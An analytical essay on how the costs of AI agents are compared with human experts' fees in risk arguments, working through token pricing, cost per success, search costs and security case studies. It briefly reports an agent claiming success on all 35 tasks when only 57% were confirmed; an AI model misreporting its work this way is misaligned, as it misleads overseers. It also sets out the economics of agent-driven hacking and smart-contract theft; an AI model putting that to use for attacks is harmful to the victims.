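# Comparing the cost of AI agents with the cost of human experts in arguments about risk

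## The argument from cost and the terms it uses

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often compare the cost of an AI agent with that of a human expert. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers give it a job that a specialist would otherwise do, such as looking for a security flaw or repairing a program, and compare the computing bill with the specialist's fee. The agent is often far cheaper, and writers tend to conclude from this that there will be more hacking and that research will go faster.

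Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) made an early claim of this kind in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They gave an agent built on GPT-4, then the most capable model, five attempts at each of fifteen security flaws on sealed-off test websites, and it succeeded in 42.7% of attempts. An average run cost $4.19, or $9.81 per website after dividing by the success rate. For comparison, they estimated that an analyst earning $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour, would take 20 minutes to check a site by hand for one flaw. Five such checks would cost roughly $80, eight times the agent's cost. They wrote that if this sort of hacking became automatic, attacks would probably become far cheaper and "much more prevalent". They also called their figures rough approximations and noted that a full analysis would require knowledge of the internal workings of criminal hacking organisations.

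Claims of the same form still appear. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (October 2026) put the cost of using an agent to test a deliberately vulnerable practice network at $112.40. It estimated that a junior human tester at $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours, costing $1,200 to $2,400. The paper calls the comparison "illustrative rather than definitive".

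A ratio of eight or twenty to one says nothing yet about how many websites people will attack. Written out, the argument that gets there has six premises:

1. The sum quoted for an attempt is its correct price.
2. The comparison charges failed attempts, and searches that turn up nothing, to the successes.
3. It also counts the human time that goes into checking the agent's output.
4. The person on the other side is the one who would really have done the work, at the right wage and hours, and the two outputs are equivalent.
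5. The comparison still holds when tasks get longer and prices change.
6. Cost was what limited the activity.

Therefore there will be more of it.

Any one of these can fail even if the others hold. Some published figures make AI look more expensive than it is, so the errors don't all favour the agent.

### What one run costs

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text. Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, equates a token to about three quarters of an English word. Providers charge one rate for input, everything given to the model, and a higher rate for output, everything it generates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the model of that name, the company's most capable generally available model.

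The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a very simple scaffold made up of a standard coding tool, a paragraph of instructions, and an isolated computing environment holding the program under study. More elaborate scaffolds split a job among several agents or make the model check its own work. The scaffold affects the cost because it determines how much text the model reads and how often. At every step it normally sends the model the whole history of the run so far, so the user can pay for the same text dozens of times.

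In an invented run of 40 steps on Fable 5.2, the instructions, tool descriptions and task fill 10,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. The model therefore reads 10,000 tokens at step 1, 12,000 at step 2, and 88,000 at step 40. Over the whole run it reads 1.96 million tokens, only 88,000 of them for the first time, and writes 20,000. The run also includes ten web searches, at Anthropic's rate of $10 per thousand, and half an hour on the company's hosted agent service, which charges $0.08 an hour.

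Through caching, providers store the history and charge less for reading it again. On Fable 5.2, reading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than the ordinary input price.

| Item | Quantity | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read for the first time | 88,000 tokens | $0.70 | $0.88 |
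| Text read again at later steps | 1,872,000 tokens | $14.98 | $0.37 |
| Text written | 20,000 tokens | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Web searches | 10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Hosted running time | 30 minutes | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Total | | $16.62 | $2.19 |

The same work by the same model costs $16.62 without caching and $2.19 with it. That more than sevenfold difference is nearly as large as the whole gap between agent and analyst in the 2024 study. The saving depends on the length of the run. In the example on Anthropic's price list, an hour of coding on the older Claude Opus 5 uses only 50,000 input tokens, and caching lowers the bill from $0.705 to $0.525. A faster mode doubles both token rates on Fable 5.2, and a guarantee that the computing stays in the United States adds a tenth to the price. Large customers also negotiate confidential discounts. A published cost per attempt, meaning the average bill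 for one run whether or not it succeeds, is hard to interpret without the model, the date and these settings.

Changing the scaffold can matter even more. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a cost of $0.25 per task on a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, compared with about $2.56 for an earlier system of comparable accuracy and about $29 for a less accurate one from 2024. The scaffold explains only part of this hundredfold difference, because the systems date from different years and were tested under slightly different conditions.

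The cost of a run also depends on which models' tokens are counted. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated organisation, where other language models play the colleagues and another model judges the result. Its cost per run covers only the agent. This is reasonable for ranking agents, but a company that wanted a second model to judge every piece of work would have to pay for the judge as well.

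### From the price of a run to a comparison

Most success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that pass. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), for example, has 690 office tasks. The best agent completed 43% of them in 2024, and the best in 2026, Claude Fable 5, completes 97.7%. Its cost per task is total spending divided by 690, so it is the average cost of an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

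Success rates can be measured per attempt or over several attempts, and the two are easy to confuse. Fang and colleagues gave their agent five tries at each flaw, and it beat 73.3% of the flaws at least once, although only 42.7% of single attempts worked. A cost per attempt has to be divided by the success rate per attempt to give the cost per success. Dividing $4.19 by 73.3% would give $5.72, which is neither the cost of an attempt nor the cost of a success. Fang and colleagues are themselves inconsistent about this. Their introduction gives $9.81 as the cost "to attempt a hack on a website", but by their later calculation an attempt costs $4.19 and the larger number allows for failures. This allowance can be small, as in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), where $0.52 a try at 76.7% success becomes $0.68 per solved task, or it can make up most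 of the total.

An agent's cost can grow so large partly because failed runs tend to be long, since an agent keeps trying and spending money until it finds the answer or the run ends. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) reports the costs of successful and failed runs separately in a test of coding agents on security tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a successful run averaged $0.44 and a failed one $3.47. An estimate based only on successful runs would therefore be much too low.

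The need to search complicates cost estimates further, because in real work nobody knows beforehand where the flaws are. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on one operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since all the runs together cost just under $20,000. It would be equally wrong to charge the full $20,000 to that one flaw, because the other runs found several dozen lesser ones. Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they moved from test sites to about 50 real ones, chosen because they looked old and neglected. The agent found only one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. The $9.81 figure does not account for such a low yield.

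Comparisons of what AI agents and human experts cost seldom include human checking. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to validate every bug report by hand before it went out, and their fees are part of the cost of finding the bugs, just as the tokens are. How much checking a task needs depends on its verifier, which is whatever is used to tell success from failure. The verifier might be an automatic crash detector, which costs almost nothing to run, or a reviewer with ten years' experience, whose time costs much more.

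The usual way to estimate the cost of a human expert is to multiply hours by a wage. *AlphaEval* (2026) is unusually open about how it does this. It multiplies the hourly rate for the occupation by 1.3, to cover benefits such as health care and pensions, and then by the hours a qualified person would need. A language model first estimates the hours, and an expert corrects the estimate. The wage is the most certain part of this formula and the hours are the least certain, but an error of a factor of two in either has the same effect on the result. Some comparisons leave out the hours. In *For €15 an hour, an AI agent outperforms human hackers, study shows*, Desmarais compares $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional tester, but the two may not do the same amount of work in an hour. The person may also provide things that the agent leaves out, and the practice-network study lists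 judgement, communication and advice on repairs.

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast, but people are also giving agents bigger jobs. *WorkBench Revisited* estimates that the open model Qwen3.5 now does better than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, sorting a single security alert takes about 1,000 tokens, a guided investigation takes 20,000 to 50,000, and fully autonomous work takes more. Token prices fell by roughly 80%, or a factor of five, in the year to early 2026, according to the same article. A security team that moved from sorting alerts to investigating them over that year would still have paid more per incident, because it would have used about 20 to 50 times as many tokens.

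The last premise, that cost was the limit, is about the world outside the experiment, so measuring what an agent costs can't support it. The limit may have been skill instead. In the research behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people had eight hours to try practice hacking exercises with the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically trained participants found the harder exercises very difficult. People without expertise can now solve all of those exercises because agents have become more capable, and cheaper chatbots would not have had that effect. So attacks may well increase, but for a reason that the cost ratio does not measure.

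A rise in activity also does not show that a fall in cost caused it. After Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level, and then to 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in free model use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them.

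### Three questions for one figure

Readers use a number like $9.81 to answer at least three questions: whether a firm can save money, whether an attacker can make a profit, and whether research can speed up.

A firm should compare the pay it would actually avoid with the full cost of acceptable work, which is the agent's bill, including failed runs, plus the cost of checking and of any work its staff still do. *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark in building engineering, shows how far the token bill can be from that full cost. An agent run cost $0.58 on average and took nine minutes, while engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task. However, 79% of agent runs met every passing threshold, compared with all of the engineers' work. A firm that cannot tell which results are bad must pay an engineer to find out. Its saving then depends on how long that takes, which the token bill does not measure.

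What matters to an attacker is expected value, which is the chance of success times what a success is worth, minus the cost of trying. Quality in the engineer's sense and an analyst's salary hardly matter. In Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), Reuters reports that one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, using about $5,000 of tokens. That is about $4 for each site tried, with a chance of success near one in twelve, and about $50 for each break-in. If a break-in brought the hacker $20 on average, each try lost about $2.50. At $500, each try gained about $37.50. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, so the value of a break-in is unknown, as are the hacker's own time and any expense other than tokens. Rewards for lawful finds show how widely the value of a success can vary.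 *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An agent that cost $50 a find would lose $40 on the smallest reward and gain $30,435 on the largest.

Research speed depends on the money and elapsed time that the whole project requires. *AutoDataBench* (2026) prices only one step in developing language models, writing the tasks used to train them. A usable task costs between $4.81 and $27.69 depending on the agent, including the cost of rejected tasks, and each working session lasts 41 to 48 minutes. The price excludes calls to the target model (the one the tasks are meant for) while the agent adjusts their difficulty, the official trial runs and the judge, all of which a laboratory has to pay for and wait for. If writing tasks takes up a tenth of a project's schedule, an agent that did it instantly and for free would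 shorten the project by a tenth at most.

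## From cost per attempt to cost per success

An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts needs four attempts on average to produce one success, and the user pays for all four. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost per success, or "cost-of-pass", as C/R, where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Let V be the cost per success, meaning the expected spending up to and including the first success. The first attempt costs C whether or not it succeeds. With probability 1 − R it fails, and the user can then expect to spend another V. So V = C + (1 − R)V, which gives V = C/R. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost per success is $8.

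V is an average, and actual bills vary widely around it. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 2% chance of success, the expected bill is $50. About half of users would finish within $35, and one in twenty would spend more than $148. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two methods with the same expected cost can carry very different risks, which their measure leaves out.

The formula holds only if attempts are independent and the chance of success stays the same from one to the next. An agent that misreads a task in the same way every time breaks both conditions. The user also needs a verifier that recognises a success without error and at no charge, or they won't know when to stop. Erol and colleagues show why the verifier matters by having a small, cheap model answer multiple-choice science questions at random. With four options it is right a quarter of the time, so its cost per success is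 four times the cost of one guess, or about $0.0002. The best real model's cost per success was $8.07, including a human expert's fee for questions the model could not answer. The random guesser is still useless, because nobody can tell which of its answers are right.

An agent's own report is also unreliable evidence of success. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install a program-analysis tool and run it on a real software project. One agent reported success on all 35 tasks, but the researchers could confirm only 57% of them. Calculating R from the agent's reports would understate the cost per success by more than 40%. Human reviewers are usually more reliable, but they cost money and also make mistakes.

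If R is zero, the cost per success is infinite. That is correct for a task the agent cannot do, but a measured rate of zero is weak evidence of this unless there were many attempts. After five failures in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

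Most published success rates are averages over many tasks, and dividing the cost per attempt by an average can greatly understate the cost of finishing every task. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 2% of the time on the other half, at $1 an attempt. The mean success rate is 46%, which suggests a cost per success of $2.17. But an easy task costs $1.11 per success and a hard one $50, so finishing every task costs an average of $25.56 per task, almost twelve times as much. If all attempts cost the same, any error is always an underestimate, because 1/R rises ever more steeply as the success rate R falls. The underestimate is larger if attempts at hard tasks also cost more.

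The $2.17 is the correct average cost per success when it does not matter which tasks succeed. A user who makes one attempt at each of 100 such tasks spends $100 and gets 46 successes, 45 of them on easy tasks. A criminal who does not care which websites he breaks into can work at that price, but a firm that needs one particular program repaired cannot count on it.

Fang and colleagues published a success rate for each of their fifteen website flaws, so their 2024 figures can serve as a test. Their agent exploited two flaws on all five attempts, three on only one attempt in five, and four on none. At $4.19 an attempt, a success costs $4.19 on the easiest flaws and $20.95 on the hardest ones it exploited. The average over the eleven flaws it exploited at least once is $10.44, close to the published $9.81. There is no finite average over all fifteen because the agent never succeeded on four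 of them.

These numbers are based on the assumption that every flaw costs the same to attempt. The $4.19 is an average over only five runs, and a ten-minute limit on each run held down the cost of failures.

### Retries, best-of-k scores and spending caps

In practice users set a limit on retries. For a single task with a fixed R, such a limit leaves the cost per success unchanged, because it reduces expected attempts and expected successes in the same proportion. For a mixed set of tasks it matters a great deal, since it determines how much money goes into tasks the agent will never finish. The 75 attempts by Fang and colleagues give three different costs, depending on the rule:

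| Rule | Attempts paid for | Flaws beaten | Cost per flaw beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each flaw | 15 | 6.4 | $9.82 |
| Up to five attempts, stopping at the first success | 40.1 | 11 | $15.27 |
| Five attempts at every flaw | 75 | 11 | $28.56 |

The top row matches the published figure apart from rounding. The middle row averages over the possible orders of the five attempts, and half of its spending goes to the four flaws the agent never exploited. All three costs are below the $80 that Fang and colleagues estimated for a human analyst, so their conclusion still holds, but the ratio of human cost to agent cost falls from eight to less than three.

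The bottom row shows the true cost of a "best-of-k" score, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts works. The agent's score of 73.3% required paying for five attempts at each flaw. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task will solve 89% of such tasks at least once in ten attempts. Running all ten at once is faster but more expensive, because it takes about 11 attempts per success, compared with five when the attempts run one after another and stop at the first success.

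Majority voting also multiplies the cost of each attempt, because the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Erol and colleagues tested it with three or four answers per question on six sets of questions. Although voting can improve accuracy, it never lowered the cost per success in these tests.

The best time to stop depends on what happens to the tasks the agent fails. Suppose a person can do any task in the mixed set above for $20. Retrying until the agent succeeds costs an average of $25.56 per task, so the person is cheaper. Making up to two attempts and then handing any unfinished task to the person costs an average of $11.24. After one failure, a second attempt has about a 10% chance of avoiding the $20 fee, so it saves $2.03 on average and costs $1. After two failures, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and a third attempt would save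 an average of 58 cents, less than the $1 it costs.

Erol and colleagues also use a human fallback. For each problem, they count the cost of the best model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper, so every cost is finite. In this example their method gives $10.56, which is slightly too low for a real user because a real user does not know in advance which tasks are hard.

A spending cap on each run changes both C and R. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran models through three rounds of 39 practice hacking challenges, stopping any run that reached its cap and counting it as a failure. It also calculated how DeepSeek v4 Flash would have done with a cap of $0.80 instead of $2.10. The total cost would have fallen by 38%, from $48.88 to $30.43, but the success rate only from 86.4% to 76.1%, making each success about 29% cheaper. The higher cap bought roughly 12 more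 successes for $18.45, or $1.53 each, more than four times the average cost of a success under the lower cap.

The dollar figures per solved challenge in that paper appear to be three times too high. One model's bill was $64.58, but 39 runs capped at $0.75 each could cost at most $29.25, so the bills must cover all three rounds. The paper divides them by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Counting successes from all three rounds, GPT-5.5, which had the highest success rate, cost about $0.39 per success instead of the published $1.16. The ranking of the models stays the same.

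GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average cost per success of any model Kassianik and colleagues tested. It refused the task in 106 of its 117 runs, at almost no cost, and succeeded in the other 11. That average is a poor guide to what solving the remaining challenges would cost, since a model that refuses a task once will probably refuse it again.

### What failed runs cost

Refusals are cheap, but most failures cost more than successes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), coding agents used an average of 697,700 tokens on the tasks they failed and 258,700 on the tasks they resolved. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that the median failed run read 181,806 tokens and the median completed run 81,510. Bouzenia and colleagues found a smaller gap in money than in time, with failed runs lasting about four times as long as successful ones but costing only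 1.27 times as much.

Hard tasks could cause both the failures and the extra spending, as *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) warns about its own results. Difficulty can't explain the gap in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, where every agent had the same task, but the weaker combinations of model and scaffold may have been both wasteful and unreliable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs on the same programming problems and finds that using more tokens did not bring a higher success rate, even though the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

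C in the formula therefore has to be the average cost over all runs. If S is the average cost of a successful run and F that of a failed one, the cost per success is S + F(1 − R)/R, because a user goes through (1 − R)/R failures on average before each success. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports S, F and R for four coding agents that each tried to repair 404 bugs requiring changes in several places. Google's Gemini-cli succeeded on 43% of the bugs, at $0.37 per successful run and $2.02 per failed one. Its cost per repair was therefore $3.05, and failed runs accounted for 88% of that. Dividing $0.37 by 43% would give only $0.86, because it leaves out the higher cost of failed runs.

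### Cheap tokens and expensive successes

In the same experiment, token prices were a poor guide to the cost of a success. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3-coder-flash cost $0.30 and $1.20. An average attempt cost $2.01 with the Anthropic agent and $0.59 with the Alibaba one, a much smaller gap than the list prices suggest, partly because the Anthropic agent read most of its input at the cheaper cached rate. Because the Anthropic agent repaired 93% of the bugs and the Alibaba agent only 27%, both cost $2.17 per repair. OpenAI's Codex cost only $0.22 per repair, but *Beyond Accuracy* had to estimate its token counts from transcripts, so that figure is less certain.

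A cheaper model sometimes costs less per success even though it fails more often. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, ran a small and a large OpenAI model three times each on 40 tasks, with the same written guidance. The small model succeeded 42.5% of the time at $0.0062 per attempt, and the large one 64.2% of the time at $0.0406. Each success therefore cost about $0.015 with the small model and $0.063 with the large one, more than four times as much.

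A user could also combine the two models, starting every task on the small one and passing only the failures to the large one. If a free verifier catches the failures and the large model costs no more than usual on them, this would cost about $0.030 per task. That is about a quarter less than using the large model for every task, with at least as many successes.

The scaffold can matter more than the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to two hours per task to find an input that would crash an open-source program. Three of its scaffolds used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. It also tested adding tools meant to save money, and the last row of the table shows the worst result.

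| Scaffold | Successes out of ten | Total bill | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |
| EnIGMA with a code-navigation tool | 2 | $58.22 | $29.11 |

The cost per success varies 34-fold even when the model stays the same. Lu and colleagues suggest, without having tested it separately, that EnIGMA and Cybench may waste money because they cut off the older part of the run's history, so the agent has to repeat its analysis.

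The success rates are rough because each task was run only once. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would still have about a 6% chance of scoring ten out of ten. The rates also depend on the definition of success. Any crash counted, even one caused by a different flaw from the one the benchmark intended. Under a stricter test, in which the same input must no longer crash the repaired program, OpenCode had eight successes at $1.07 each and Cybench had three at $16.45 each.

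On 20 further tasks, OpenCode with a cheaper DeepSeek model succeeded every time for a total of $4.38, or $0.22 per success. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17 and cost $132.65, or $7.80 per success. The model and the scaffold both differ, so this comparison cannot show which made the difference. The totals also exclude what the researchers spent developing their set-up.

Making each attempt cheaper can make each success more expensive. Bouzenia and colleagues removed parts of their own scaffold one at a time while keeping the model fixed. In the full version, a separate model call checks whether the work is finished. Without that check, the cost per attempt fell from $0.34 to $0.31, but the success rate fell from 89% to 69%, so the cost per success rose from $0.38 to $0.45. One of the tools that Lu and colleagues tested uses extra model calls to suggest where flaws might be. It cut the cost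 of Codex's main model by 39%, but with the extra calls included, the total cost rose by 15%.

### Adjusting a comparison with office workers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with freelancers on 16 tasks, such as analysing data, preparing financial reports and designing a web page. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An agent built on GPT-4o cost $0.94, which the paper reports as a saving of 96.2%, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, a saving of 90.4%. These are costs per attempt. The paper's appendix gives success rates for both the agents and the freelancers, neither of whom always succeeded.

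| Worker | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Saving per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | $24.79 | 84.6% | $29.30 | |
| Agent with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% | $2.72 | 91% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% | $4.75 | 84% |

After the adjustment, the freelancers cost 11 times as much as the GPT-4o agent, down from 26 times, and six times as much as the Claude agent, down from ten. Both agents are still far cheaper than the freelancers, not counting the cost of checking the agents' work.

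Even the adjusted figures average together very different kinds of work. The Claude agent's success rate was 92% on writing and 41% on data analysis. If both kinds of task cost the average $2.39 to attempt, a success costs $2.61 in writing and $5.89 in data analysis.

The success rates may also be unsuitable for this calculation. Wang and colleagues scored each task at several checkpoints, so the rates may include credit for partly finished work. An average of 50% could mean that the agent completes half of the tasks or that it gets halfway through all of them. In the second case R is zero, and retrying would never produce finished work.

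## The cost of searching when most attempts find nothing

A benchmark task has a solution, so an agent that keeps trying may eventually reach it. But when an agent looks for unknown security flaws, many programs contain none it could use, and scanning them still costs money. A fair comparison has to include this spending, called the search cost, in the cost of the flaws the agent does find.

Suppose a user scans N targets at c dollars each. A share p of the targets contain a flaw, and the agent finds an existing flaw with probability d. The whole scan costs Nc and yields Npd finds on average, so

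cost per find = c / (p × d)

If a scan costs $1, one target in 100 has a flaw, and each scan of a flawed target has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, then finding one flaw takes 200 scans and costs $200 on average. Of those scans, 198 are of targets with no flaw. A user who already knew which targets had flaws would pay only $2 per flaw found, which is the ordinary cost per success.

After a failed scan, the user cannot tell whether the target has no flaws or the agent missed one, so each repeated search costs more per flaw found. Among 1,000 targets like those above, ten have flaws, and a first pass finds five of them at $200 each. A second pass has to cover the other 995 targets to find two or three more, at about $400 each. By contrast, when a task is known to be solvable and the attempts are independent, the tenth try is as likely to succeed as the first.

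Unsuccessful searches raise the cost of each flaw found, but they don't always make an agent more expensive relative to a human. Fang and colleagues' agent found one flaw on about 50 real websites. At their test cost of $4.19 per attempt, trying each site once would cost about $210, more than twenty times their published figure of $9.81. A human analyst at $80 a site would have cost $4,000 for the same 50 sites. If the agent and the human search the same sites equally well, the unsuccessful searches raise both costs by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio changes when one of them is better at choosing where to look.

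The price of a scan also varies greatly with the size of the target. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested older models on whole open-source projects and found that scanning one project could cost as much as $1,247.66. The longest scan took more than three days.

### A scan of 2,849 smart contracts

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in two research training programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, reported the costs and returns of a complete search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that automatically hold and move money on a blockchain. Researchers can run an attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain and measure how much a thief would have taken. The team ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws.

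The scan with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two flaws that a thief could have used, at an average cost of $1,738 per flaw. In the simulation, the two flaws were worth $3,694, an average of $1,847, so the average profit was $109 per flaw. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws, but the calculation uses GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run.

Two finds in 2,849 scans make p × d about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. The experiment can't separate p from d, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. Any forecast of the cost per find depends on that number. If the agent found half of the flaws, a perfect agent would only halve the cost, to $869, and further savings would have to come from cheaper scans or better targets. If it found one flaw in twenty, better agents alone could cut the cost to a twentieth.

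Xiao and colleagues selected the 2,849 contracts by taking every contract that went live on one blockchain over six months and applying a series of cheap filters, so the sample was far from random. The last column below shows what it would have cost to scan all the contracts left at each stage, at $1.22 each.

| Contracts remaining | Number | Cost of scanning them all |
|---|---|---|
| All new contracts | 9,437,874 | $11.5 million |
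| Those that issue a standard type of token | 73,542 | $89,700 |
| Those whose token traded in the previous month | 39,000 | $47,600 |
| Those with published source code | 23,500 | $28,700 |
| Those whose token had at least $1,000 available for trading | 2,849 | $3,476 |

The filters removed all but one contract in 3,300 before the agent read anything. They selected for contracts that were active, readable and worth robbing. None of them looked for signs of a flaw, and for this reason Xiao and colleagues call their costs "a rough upper bound". They argue that an attacker could use cheap clues in a contract's code and history to skip more of the hopeless cases. (They also expect the cost to fall because newer models need fewer tokens per successful attack.)

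If a better filter keeps a share k of the contracts and a share r of the flawed ones, it multiplies the cost per find by k/r. For example, a filter that kept a tenth of the contracts and half of the flawed ones would lower the cost from $1,738 to about $350. It would also halve the number of finds, so an attacker would need to start with twice as many contracts to find as many flawed ones as before.

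The argument about target selection is sound, but "upper bound" is too strong for an estimate based on two finds. If finds occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in a scan of this size is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the cost per find could be from $480 to $14,400. Even if the true average is two, about 40% of similar scans would find one flaw or none. This scan would have lost money if it had found only one of the two flaws, since the larger was worth only about $2,500.

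The value of a find is even less certain than its cost. The same $2,500 flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier. Values also vary widely between flaws. In the team's benchmark of contracts that thieves had robbed, the agents exploited 19 flaws in contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. These flaws were worth up to $4.6 million in total, and two of them made up 92% of that value. The mean for all 19 was about $242,000, but the other 17 averaged around $22,000.

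When values are this uneven, a small scan will usually miss the most valuable finds. Suppose one find in a hundred is worth $1 million. Such finds add $10,000 to the average value, yet a scan with only two finds has a 98% chance of missing them. The $109 profit could therefore be far too low an estimate. It could also be too high, since contracts that hold millions probably attract more auditors and thieves, who may already have found the easy flaws.

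Xiao and colleagues do not calculate a profit for the benchmark, because they had selected contracts known to be vulnerable. *CyberChainBench* (2026) shows how large the effect of such selection can be. Its best agent took $57.4 million in simulated funds from 200 contracts with known flaws, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. It gained about $120,000 for every dollar spent, while the search of contracts with no known flaws returned $1.06. The agents and prices differ, but most of the gap must come from the choice of targets, because thieves had already shown that the benchmark contracts could be robbed at a profit.

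The $109 profit also doesn't account for labour or competition. The whole scan made a profit of $218, which would pay an analyst at $50 an hour for less than four and a half hours. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. If rivals found half of the flaws first, the cost per usable find would double to $3,476 and the search would lose money. A defender who is paid only a fraction of a flaw's value would need an even lower cost per find to make a profit.

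### One operating system, a thousand runs

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is a different case because one large program can contain many flaws. The find rate is then the average number of finds per run, and the cost per find depends on which finds are counted. Carlini and colleagues did about a thousand runs at an average of just under $20 each, so the successful run, at under $50, was not unusually cheap.

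Because "several dozen" further findings is not an exact count, the table uses an assumed total of 40 to 60 findings. The figure of five serious findings in its third row is also an assumption, made purely for illustration.

| What counts as a find | Spending counted | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|
| The most serious flaw, counting only its own run | under $50 | under $50 |
| Any finding | under $20,000 | about $330 to $500 |
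| A serious flaw, if there were five | under $20,000 | about $4,000 |
| The most serious flaw, counting every run | under $20,000 | under $20,000 |

A maintainer who wants to repair everything should use the second row. The most serious flaw offered a way to crash other people's machines, and an attacker who needs that may find the other flaws worthless and should use one of the last two rows. The top row doesn't help either of them plan a search because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "Like any search process, we can't know in advance which run will succeed."

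Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs searching FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. They found a 16-year-old flaw and several others that they consider important. FFmpeg's developers had repaired three of the flaws before publication, so each find cost at most about $3,300 on average, and probably much less, since many more were still awaiting repair. Finding the 16-year-old flaw was remarkable because others had tested the program so heavily, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with it.

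The cost per find can depend as much on what counts as a find as on the number of runs. In another test, Mythos Preview made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, or about one for every 12 runs. Ten runs, or about one in 700, reached the most severe category, complete control of the program. If every run costs the same, a find in that category costs about 60 times as much as a mild one.

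After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser. Two attempts succeeded, which works out to about $2,000 per success, and Anthropic put the cost of finding a flaw an order of magnitude lower. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. At the same total cost, that would be about $22 per success. A better model can therefore make exploiting flaws cheaper without changing how many places without flaws the search has to cover.

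Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of searches that found nothing by having the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. If the ratings are any good, the cost per find rises as the search continues, which the average hides. Suppose each run costs $20, the first 200 runs make 20 finds, and the next 800 make another 20. The average is $500 per find, but the early finds cost $200 each and the later ones $800, which is the relevant figure for a user deciding whether to continue.

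### Knowing where to look

Soon after Anthropic published its results, other companies asked whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, inexpensive models recovered much of the same analysis when given the relevant code. This is good evidence about a model's ability to recognise a flaw, but hindsight selection makes it a poor measure of the cost of finding one, because someone else had already paid to learn which code was relevant.

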